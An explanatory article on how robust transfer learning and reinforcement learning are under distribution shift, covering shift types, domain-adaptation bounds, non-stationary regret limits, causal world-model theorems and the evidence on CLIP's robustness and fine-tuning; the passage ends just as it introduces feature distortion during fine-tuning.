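# Transfer learning and reinforcement learning under changing conditions: what the evidence shows about robustness

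## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust when conditions change?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its performance under conditions that differ from those of its training. It matters most where conditions keep changing and mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine, flood and storm forecasting, driving and robotics. In these fields, engineers often use transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task or dataset for another, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward. Both methods have a reputation for making systems adaptable, but how well they do so depends a good deal on what has changed.

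The underlying difficulty is that developers fit models to examples instead of writing rules by hand. Training a diagnostic model gradually adjusts a large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) until the model's answers match the known diagnoses of past patients. The developers then test the model on patients whose records they held back. A good score is reassuring only to the extent that future patients resemble the ones in the records. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients but found it hard to get blood from healthy men, so it collected the healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would probably have failed on real patients.

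A distribution here describes which cases occur and how often. The training distribution produced the examples the model learned from, and the deployment distribution produces the cases the system receives in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the two. A case is in-distribution if it is like the training data, and out-of-distribution if it differs in some stated respect, such as coming from a new hospital or involving heavier snowfall.

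### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let x be an input, such as an image or a list of symptoms, and y the right answer, or label. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
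- **Label shift** is a change in P(y) while each label goes on producing the same kinds of input. During an outbreak more people have the disease, but a sick person's symptoms are what they always were.
- **Concept drift** (some authors write "concept shift") is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, and a patient who would have received the diagnosis last year no longer does.

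Distinguishing these kinds of change matters because they have different remedies. Under covariate shift, developers can give extra weight to the old examples that most resemble the new conditions, which requires new inputs but no new labels. This method fails if the new conditions include cases that could never have appeared in the old data. Concept drift usually requires new labels. No method works if anything at all may change, so every claim of robustness depends on some assumption about what stays fixed. In an example from the same textbook chapter, every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, and no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish this from no change.

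*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), a study of how models age, notes that the three forms of change often occur together. Researchers also use the terms loosely. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) illustrates label shift with new COVID-19 variants that cause a dry cough less often than the early ones did. This is not a pure label shift under the definition above, because the disease no longer produces the same symptoms.

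### A worked example: the same alarm in two hospitals

Suppose a hospital alarm goes off for 80% of patients who are ill (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of those who are not (its specificity). In a ward of 1,000 patients where 10% are ill, it goes off for 80 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 others. So 80 of its 170 alerts, or about 47%, are correct.

If the same alarm moves to a hospital where 2% of 1,000 patients are ill, it goes off for 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 others. Only about 14% of the alerts (16 of 114) are correct, so a nurse who answers them would find the alarm much worse. Yet the model has not changed, and its overall accuracy (the share of all patients it classifies correctly) has risen from 89% to 89.8%, because it classifies healthy patients more accurately than ill ones and a larger share of patients here are healthy.

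For prevalence p, the share of patients who are ill, the general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

This is label shift, and the example shows that the categories overlap even by definition. The probability that a patient with a given set of symptoms is ill has changed, which is a change in P(y | x), the quantity that defines concept drift. But here the new prevalence accounts for the whole change, which makes it correctable. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to recover the new label frequencies without new labels. In the alarm's case, the share of patients who set it off must equal 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p). If the new hospital counts alerts for 11.4% of its patients, solving for p gives a prevalence of 2%. The method works even for an inaccurate model, provided that the alarm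 goes off at different rates for ill and healthy patients. It also requires that the change really is label shift. If a faulty sensor changed the alert rate, the method would produce an equally precise but wrong estimate.

The example also treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does, but this is only roughly true. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a review of 23 meta-analyses found that specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each extra percentage point of prevalence. If the alarm's specificity rose at the same rate as prevalence fell, it would be between about 91% and 94% in the second hospital, and 15% to 21% of the alerts there would be right, still far below 47%.

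When COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals, a sepsis model issued 43% more daily alerts even though there were 35% fewer patients, and one hospital system switched the alerts off (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false or may have reflected sicker patients.

### Transfer learning and reinforcement learning

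Transfer learning usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers train a model on a large and varied dataset, such as millions of images. In fine-tuning, they train it further, but more briefly, on a narrower task. A variant that takes less computation leaves the pretrained part frozen and trains only a small final layer on top of it, as Holzinger and Colletti did with their pretrained image models. Developers hope that features learned from varied data will still work under conditions that a small, specialised dataset never covered. They can also keep up with slow change by updating the existing weights a little with recent data, which takes much less computation than starting again.

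Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, a system whose actions affect what happens to it next. For example, at each step a delivery robot's surroundings, called the environment, are in some state s, which includes the robot's position, the people nearby and the ice on the pavement. The robot receives only an observation o of this state, such as a camera image, and its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ (the transition), and a scoring rule written by the designers gives a reward r, perhaps positive for a delivered parcel and negative for a collision. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward over time. Designers usually discount later rewards, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1.

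Unlike a classifier, the robot doesn't need to be given the correct answer at each step during training, but its own choices determine which situations it learns from. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also includes an internal state, a kind of memory that the agent updates with each observation.

RL is considered adaptable largely because an agent can, in principle, keep learning by trial and error after conditions change. But many deployed policies are frozen, meaning they are no longer updated by training. Unless a frozen driving policy carries some memory of recent steps, it will respond to the thousandth icy corner exactly as it did to the first.

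### Five things that can change around an agent

With an agent there is more to shift than inputs and labels. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the probability of everything that happens in one step and split it into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

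From left to right, the factors are the state, the resulting observation, the action, the next state and the reward. A separate mechanism generates each one, and any of these five mechanisms can change. The state's mechanism is whatever sets the starting conditions, since the transitions produce every later state.

A change can occur between training and deployment, which Wibowo and colleagues call the out-of-distribution regime, or while the agent is operating, which makes the environment non-stationary. It can also do both. The delivery robot could meet all of these:

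| What changes | Between training and deployment | During operation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Training runs began at one depot; real rounds begin at another | The company moves the depot |
| Observation | The real camera sits lower than the simulated one | Road salt clouds the lens |
| Policy implementation | Engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip | A software update rounds the network's outputs more coarsely |
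| Transition dynamics | The robot learned on dry pavement and delivers on ice | A tyre slowly loses air |
| Reward | Training rewarded speed; the customer cares about intact parcels | The city starts to fine robots that block the pavement |

On this account, a shift is a change in the mechanism that generates the data, so new-looking data alone do not count as one. The robot sees a different scene every second even when pedestrians walk as they always have, and no shift has occurred. If they start stepping aside for the robot, the transition dynamics have changed, and that is a shift. It is not a shift when the robot's own learning takes it down streets that were rare in its training data, although this can cause other problems.

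Shifts can also be undetectable from the agent's first observations. In an example from the same paper, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored. "Left" still appears in 70% of first observations, so they don't reveal that both mechanisms have changed. The camera fault may become apparent only when the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

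The five categories used by Wibowo and colleagues are one of several ways to classify shifts. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for robust RL, lists six sources of shift: dynamics, observation, action, reward or cost, latency (delays in sensing or acting) and semantics (changes in the look or layout of the scene). It has no separate category for Wibowo and colleagues' policy-implementation shift. The two schemes can also classify the same change differently. If a worn motor distorts the robot's commands, Chen and colleagues count an action shift, but Wibowo and colleagues would count a shift in transition dynamics, because the policy chose the same action and the world responded differently. A study of "action noise" and a study of "changed dynamics" may therefore be testing the same thing.

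### Robustness, adaptation and the need to name the shift

Freiesleben and Grote argue that a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far it changes) and a tolerance (how much loss is acceptable). For the hospital alarm, the modifier could be prevalence, the domain 2% to 10% and the tolerance five percentage points. The alarm is then robust if the target is sensitivity, which the example holds fixed, but it fails by a wide margin if the target is the share of alerts that are right.

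Adaptation, unlike robustness, is a change in behaviour after the shift that uses experience from the new conditions. Suppose two delivery robots each complete 95% of their rounds until the pavements freeze. One drops to 60% and is back at 90% within a week, while the other drops to 80% and stays there. The second is more robust to ice, and the first adapts better. An average over the month would hide this difference, and which robot is preferable depends on how much harm the first week's failures do. Wibowo and colleagues therefore measure the immediate effect of a shift, before any further learning, separately from the recovery. They also count an agent as adapting if it uses its memory of recent steps to change course while its parameters stay fixed.

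Robustness to one kind of shift is weak evidence of robustness to others, because the mechanisms are separate and a defence against one may not help with another. For example, training a robot on blurred images does not teach it to brake on ice. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the component that shifted, and Chen and colleagues found that the shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. To be usable, a claim of robustness therefore has to specify the component that changed and the timing and size of the change.

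### What makes an environment both dynamic and risky

An AI system can cause some of the changes it has to handle. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender bases decisions on this pattern, all the applicants wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment.

How much error is tolerable also depends on how serious the consequences are. Freiesleben and Grote point out that a model supporting clinical decisions can be allowed much less error than one that filters emails from fraudulent publishers. Serious consequences also restrict learning by trial and error, since each error harms someone.

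Late or missing feedback makes the combination treacherous. A forecaster has to wait for the weather, and a bank confirms fraud only after a dispute. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), the true answer in fraud detection arrives 30 to 180 days after the decision. Until then, a monitor can detect only changes in the inputs, so it misses a pure concept drift. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a decline in which precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. No monitor that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. A detector that used true outcomes fired soon after the decline began if the outcomes were available at once, and several steps late (a step was about 1.7 days) if they took a week. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health,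 it never fired within the simulated period.

Some feedback never arrives. A bank, for example, does not find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from late feedback. If the delay does not depend on the model's decision or the outcome, the measured performance is out of date. If the decision determines which outcomes are observed, the measurement is biased, and waiting longer does not fix it. The bank would have to approve some of the applicants its model rejects, and accept the losses, to find out how often those rejections are wrong.

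## When can learning from one setting be relied on in another?

When a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained elsewhere, learning theory can provide an upper bound on the model's error on local patients. But nobody can measure one of the terms in that bound without some correct diagnoses from the new hospital.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the guarantee for yes-or-no classification. Call the training setting the source and the new one the target. Suppose that developers pick a rule h from some family of candidates, such as all rules that raise an alarm above some threshold. Then:

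target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

- **Source error** is how often h is wrong in the training setting. Developers can estimate it from labelled source data.
- **½d** is a distance between the two sets of inputs. Take any two rules in the family and measure how often they disagree with each other in each setting. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it.
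- **λ** is the source error plus the target error of the best single rule for both settings, meaning the rule in the family that makes this sum smallest. Estimating it takes target labels.

When developers estimate d from samples, the bound gains a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best single rule. On target inputs, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on target inputs than on source inputs, where it is at most the sum of the two rules' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

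For a small case, take a blood marker that reads low, medium or high:

| Marker | Source patients | Target patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 50% |
| Medium | 5% | 25% |
| High | 25% | 25% |

In both hospitals, patients with a low marker are healthy and those with a high marker are ill. Patients with a medium marker are also ill in the source hospital, but they are rare there, and the developers choose a rule that flags only a high marker. Its source error is 5%. This rule and one that flags a medium or high marker disagree on 5% of source patients and 25% of target patients. No pair of rules has a larger gap between the hospitals, so ½d is 20%. If patients with a medium marker are also ill in the target hospital, the "medium or high" rule makes no errors in either hospital and λ is zero. The bound on target error is then 5% + 20% + 0 = 25%, which equals the chosen rule's actual target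 error.

If the target laboratory calibrates its test differently and its medium patients are healthy, the learned rule makes no mistakes there. It is now also the best single rule, with errors of 5% and 0%, so λ is 5% and the bound rises to 30%. The bound still holds, but it is only an upper limit and can be far above the actual error.

Target labels reduce the dependence on both d and λ. If training gives weight α to errors on target examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A larger α lowers this bound but relies more on the target sample, which is usually small. In a sentiment classification test, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues found that intermediate weights did better than using only source data, using only target data or counting every example equally.

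Since d is measurable, a popular family of methods tries to shrink it by learning features that look the same in both settings. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this makes transfer fail. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the label is "yes" above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the label is "yes" below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is perfect in both settings. A feature that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input makes the two sets of inputs coincide between 0 and 1, so d falls to zero. But "yes" is now the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. The source and target errors of any rule using this feature therefore add up to 100%, so a rule that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target case. The alignment raises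 λ from 0 to 1, and this cannot be detected from the unlabelled data.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

The two versions of the target hospital above have the same shares of low, medium and high markers, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. Yet the right answer for the medium patients, who make up a quarter of the total, is opposite in the two versions. Any rule's mistakes on these patients across the two versions add up to 25% of all patients. Without labels or further assumptions, the lowest possible worst-case error is therefore 12.5%, which tossing a coin for each medium patient would achieve.

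Knowing that the relation between marker and illness has not changed (pure covariate shift) would settle this case, because the source data show that medium patients are ill. In general, this knowledge is not enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a counterexample in which source inputs lie on the odd points of a fine grid, target inputs lie on the even points, and all source labels are 0. The two sets are so finely interleaved that d is tiny, and because they share no inputs, covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. A learner receives the same data whether the target labels are all 0 or all 1, so its error rates in the two cases sum to 100% and it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

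A companion theorem covers the case where a good joint rule exists but the inputs are far apart. Together, the two theorems show that without target labels, a general guarantee requires both a small d and a small λ, and that assuming covariate shift can't replace either. These results describe worst cases. Assuming that neighbouring inputs mostly have similar labels would rule out the odd-and-even grid, and adaptation presumably often works in practice because something like this holds. However, unlabelled data can't confirm that it does.

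The same paper warns that reweighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, can increase error if the labels have also changed. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The candidate rules answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7 and misclassifies the top tenth of inputs. If all target inputs lie above 0.9 and keep their source label of 1, this rule is wrong on every one, while reweighting brings the error close to zero. If the target labels above 0.9 have flipped to 0, ordinary training is perfect and reweighting is wrong almost everywhere. A developer who has only unlabelled target data cannot tell these two cases apart.

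Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these can be unlabelled target examples, which are often much easier to obtain than labelled ones.

### Negative transfer

A high target error does not by itself mean that transfer did harm, since starting afresh might have been worse. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made the comparison precise. Let A(S, T) be the model that a training algorithm A produces from source data S and target data T, and let A(∅, T) be what the same algorithm produces from the target data alone. Negative transfer occurs when

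target error of A(S, T) > target error of A(∅, T)

and the difference is the negative transfer gap. If a model has 12% error with the source data and 10% without, the gap is two percentage points. The algorithm has to be the same on both sides. Comparing a transferred model with the best method anyone has devised for the target would mix the effect of the source data with the effect of a better algorithm.

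By this definition, negative transfer depends on how much labelled target data there is. With none, the alternative is close to guessing, so almost any source helps, but with plenty, even a slightly different source can hurt. More target labels also help an algorithm identify which parts of the source still apply, so adding them can either increase or reduce negative transfer. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to a difference between the source and target joint distributions of inputs and labels, combined with an algorithm that fails to discard the part that differs. They had to alter standard benchmark datasets to study this because the settings in them were too alike. A good transfer result on an unaltered benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a target that differs more from the source.

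### Environments that keep changing

The cases discussed so far involve a single shift, from source to target. An agent in a non-stationary environment has to keep learning while its knowledge goes out of date, and there is a limit to how well any method can do this.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, considered a gambler who repeatedly chooses among K slot machines with payouts between 0 and 1. The average payouts may change at any step. To get the total variation V, take the largest change in any machine's average at each step and add these up over all T steps. Dynamic regret is the gambler's expected shortfall against an oracle that always plays the machine that is currently best. For any strategy, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times

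(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

The exponents follow from dividing the T steps into blocks of length L, with K held fixed. In each block one machine, drawn at random, pays about 1/√L more than the others, which is slightly too little to detect reliably before the block ends. The gambler loses about √L per block, or T/√L in all. Shorter blocks would increase the total loss, but each new block uses up about 1/√L of the permitted variation. The shortest blocks that V allows have length (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a total loss of V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

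The loss per step is of order (V/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average rate of change, so if the environment changes a thousand times more slowly, the loss falls only tenfold. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million steps is about 10,000 for V = 1 and 100,000 for V = 1,000, compared with about 1,000 if the payouts never change. If V grows in proportion to T, the learner's loss per step relative to the oracle doesn't shrink with more experience.

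A simple strategy that discards everything it has learned at fixed intervals nearly achieves the limit. The intervals are roughly (T/V)^(2/3) steps, which is 10,000 steps for V = 1 and 100 for V = 1,000. Longer intervals give steadier estimates but include more payouts that no longer apply. In simulations with two machines and V fixed, Besbes and colleagues found that regret grew as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. When V grew as √T, regret grew faster than predicted over runs of this length, with a measured exponent of 0.92 rather than 0.83.

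The limit applies to the hardest pattern of change, in which nothing learned in one block helps in the next. Seasonal change is easier to handle if the agent can learn the cycle. Rare changes are also easier, because regret can stay on the order of √T when the best machine changes only a fixed number of times.

RL has the same limit with more ways to incur it, because transitions can change as well as rewards. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, proved a lower bound proportional to

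(S · A · V)^(1/3) · H^(2/3) · T^(2/3)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and V now adds up changes in both rewards and transitions. Their algorithm also works by periodic restarts and comes within a factor of H^(1/3) of the bound. A version that does not need to know V in advance has a weaker guarantee. *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (2021) draws the corresponding conclusion about fast change: a problem whose total variation grows in proportion to T is unlearnable. Regret is also a lenient measure for risky settings. To notice that a once-bad action has become good, an agent has to keep trying it, and regret counts a failed trial as lost reward however much harm it did.

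### Does robustness require a causal model?

Correlations can break when conditions change, but knowledge of causes may still hold. A causal model consists of a graph showing which variables influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. It can predict the effect of an intervention, such as giving every patient a drug, which correlations alone generally cannot.

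Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned at least an approximate causal world model. The shifts they consider are "local interventions", which fix, move or flip the value of a variable, and random mixtures of these. If the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible under every such shift, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. For small δ the model's error grows in proportion to δ, and at δ = 0 the model is exact. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find near-optimal decisions.

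A simplified case shows how decisions can reveal a causal fact. A drug causes a complication in an unknown share q of patients. The agent decides whether to call a specialist, and scores 1 if it calls when the patient has the complication or doesn't call when the patient does not. A mixture of two interventions then gives a share p of patients the complication for certain and gives the rest the drug. The agent knows p but cannot tell the patients apart. Calling is better when the total share with the complication, p + (1 − p)q, is above ½. If an optimal agent switches to calling at p = 0.375, then q must be 0.2. The proof uses switching points like this one to recover the whole graph and its probabilities.

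How much this implies about real systems depends on the assumptions:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all relevant variables, including hidden ones. A driving policy that copes with rain and snow has met a tiny part of that set. Richens and Everitt expect agents with narrower robustness to yield some causal knowledge, but less of it.
- The agent is told which shift has occurred. This sounds like a weakness but isn't one, because any knowledge required for known shifts is also required for the harder task of handling unknown ones.
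- The best decision must depend on the environment. If one action is always best, the agent needs no model.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment on the way to the utility. This fits diagnosis but excludes most of RL.

The last restriction may matter least in the long run. Richens and Everitt thought it mainly simplified the proofs, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title extends the claim to agents "even under mediation", meaning when decisions do act through the environment. The first post in a series about the paper on the forum LessWrong, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls the result the "Causal Good Regulator Theorem", after an older claim that every good controller of a system must have a model of it. A later post planned for the series relaxes one of the main assumptions.

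The theorem shows that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its policy contains the same information as one. It does not show that the agent stores a causal graph or reasons with one, so it gives engineers no direct reason to build one in. This reading fits experiments in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), where an explicit causal graph brought no direct gain when the model could observe everything, but helped under partial observation and when the layout of the environment changed.

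The theorem limits what transfer learning can achieve with source data alone. Suppose records show fever and infection occurring together. If infection causes fever, a drug that lowers fever won't change the infection rate, but if fever causes infection, it will. A model that must handle shifts in both variables has to capture the direction of causation, which the joint frequencies in the source data generally do not determine, however many records there are. Unlabelled data from other settings can help in principle, as can experiments or assumptions about how the data arise.

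In later work, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did cover agents that act on their environment. They considered goals made of up to n successive sub-goals, and an agent whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By offering the agent either-or goals and watching which it pursues, an observer can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

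√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, a perfect agent and goals of 201 steps, the error is at most 0.05. Agents that optimise only for the immediate next state need not contain any such model. The proof assumes a fully observed environment whose transition probabilities never change, so it applies to an agent with new goals in a familiar environment but does not show what an agent must know when the environment changes.

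## Does pretraining make models more robust, and does fine-tuning undo it?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from image classification, especially ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "school bus" and "acoustic guitar". Five other test sets reuse its categories with different pictures. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from unusual angles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard network misclassified.

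### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted sets too, so a high score on sketches may only reflect a better model overall. To separate the two, researchers plot each model as a point, with its ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on a shifted set on the vertical axis. Networks that learned only from ImageNet tend to fall close to a single line, whatever their design. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced, is a model's height above that line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

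ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ImageNet accuracy of f)

where β is the line's prediction.

Suppose three ordinary networks score 60%, 70% and 80% on ImageNet and 45%, 57% and 69% on a shifted set. The line through them is β(a) = 1.2a − 27. A new model scores 75% on ImageNet and 70% on the shifted set. The line predicts 63%, so its effective robustness is 7 points. Another model scores 85% and 75%, exactly as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. It is still the better model to deploy on either set. Effective robustness is useful for finding out what makes models robust, and much less so for choosing one. (In real plots the axes are stretched near 0% and 100%, because the relation is straighter that way.)

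Randomly removing training images lowers a network's accuracy but moves it along the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift, so more data of the same kind does not add effective robustness. The measure also requires a linear trend. ImageNet-A does not produce one, because its images were selected for being misclassified by one particular network, and Fang and colleagues leave it out of some of their plots.

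### CLIP and its training data

OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP was trained on 400 million images and their captions to match each image to its own caption. It can classify images "zero-shot", without fine-tuning, by choosing the caption that fits best from a list such as "a photo of a lemon" and "a photo of a library".

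One version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, about the same as ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's own labels. On sketches, CLIP scored 60.2%. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), networks trained only on ImageNet typically lose more than half of their accuracy on the shifted test sets, which would leave a network like ResNet-101 below 38%. Overall, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets. No earlier technique had produced consistent gains on these sets.

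CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and its training on captions seemed the most likely explanation for its robustness. To test this, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these captions by CLIP's method and another on the ordinary category labels. The two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

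They also tried to get the robustness without captions, using about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP's method does produce it. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose text named exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training with all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar. In over a hundred experiments, changing the wording of the captions at test time raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy. Networks trained only on ImageNet pictures, with objectives related to CLIP's, had almost no effective robustness.

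The remaining explanation is the choice of training images. Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to the diversity of these images, and say captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied images without labelling each one. But the experiments swapped whole datasets and never varied diversity on its own, so the evidence about which property of the images matters is weaker than the strong evidence that the images matter.

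Another explanation is that web data already contain many images like those in the test. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched training data for near duplicates of ImageNet-Sketch pictures. LAION-400M, an open dataset used to train versions of CLIP, contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches unlike anything in the training data to as high as 69% on those with duplicates there.

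To find out how much close matches to the test images mattered, they removed some of them from LAION. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that resembled it more than the closest ImageNet training image did, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some benchmarks but stayed high overall, so close matches cannot explain most of the gain. The amount of data doesn't explain it either, because CLIP did about as well when retrained without the three quarters of LAION that least resembled the benchmarks.

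The pruned data presumably still held many drawings, because the pruning removed only images that were especially close to the test drawings. So ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet, but perhaps not for CLIP. This hardly matters to someone who just needs to classify sketches, but it matters a lot to someone hoping that CLIP's robustness will extend to conditions that are rare on the web.

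### Which failures pretraining can fix

If pretraining works by covering conditions missing from the fine-tuning data, it should not help when those data cover the conditions but are misleading. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found roughly this pattern. They fitted the accuracy line to 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, then added 55 pretrained networks that other developers had fine-tuned on it. Some of the pretrained networks were well above the line on sketches, but none was more than 1.80 points above it on ImageNet-V2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned images. Zero-shot CLIP models had roughly halved the usual 12-point loss on ImageNet-V2, so fine-tuning seems to remove most of that gain.

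Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose all the training photographs were taken by day, so that a "darkness" feature is zero in every one. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the darkness weight never moves. In general, if training starts from weights w₀ and the training loss has a minimum, the final weights are

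w = w_ref + (the part of w₀ in directions that never vary in the training data)

where w_ref depends only on the fine-tuning data. On daytime photographs, the model ends up behaving the same way wherever it started. At night, its behaviour also depends on the darkness weight, which it inherited from pretraining.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea in deep networks, using altered versions of ImageNet. In one shift, a colour tint that had gone with particular categories during training no longer did. In another, the categories became more or less common. Neither shift introduced anything new to the pictures, and pretrained networks had close to zero effective robustness to both. The other two shifts introduced random tints or upside-down pictures, which the fine-tuning data had never contained, and pretraining helped substantially with both. For natural shifts, the researchers used a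 classifier to divide the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R into those that could have passed for ImageNet photographs and those that could not. In both datasets, pretraining helped much more with the unfamiliar-looking pictures.

When data are biased, fine-tuning on a small balanced set can therefore produce a more robust model than fine-tuning on the full dataset. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A network that learns hair colour from it can rely on gender and then do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave it hardly any effective robustness on the group it classified least accurately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then took 32 photographs of women and made an edited copy of each with the opposite hair colour, so the two classes differed only in that respect. Fine-tuning on these 64 images produced an accurate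 and robust model, even though none of them showed men. Networks trained from scratch on this kind of data were much less accurate, even with many more examples.

Pretraining also combines well with methods that deal with bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on satellite images from the region of the world where the model did worst. Pretraining improved accuracy there, and so did retraining the last layer on equal numbers of images from each region. Using both helped most, and the two methods corrected errors on mostly different images.

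The division is only a rule of thumb, because pretraining can sometimes help with biased data. Tu and colleagues had earlier found that pretrained language models can handle misleading correlations better when the fine-tuning data contain a few counterexamples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, because the model has to extrapolate from those few cases.

### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

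Pretraining supplies a deep classifier's feature extractor. The last layer, or head, turns the features into an answer and is usually new. Full fine-tuning changes both at once. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can make the model less accurate on data that differs from the fine-tuning data.

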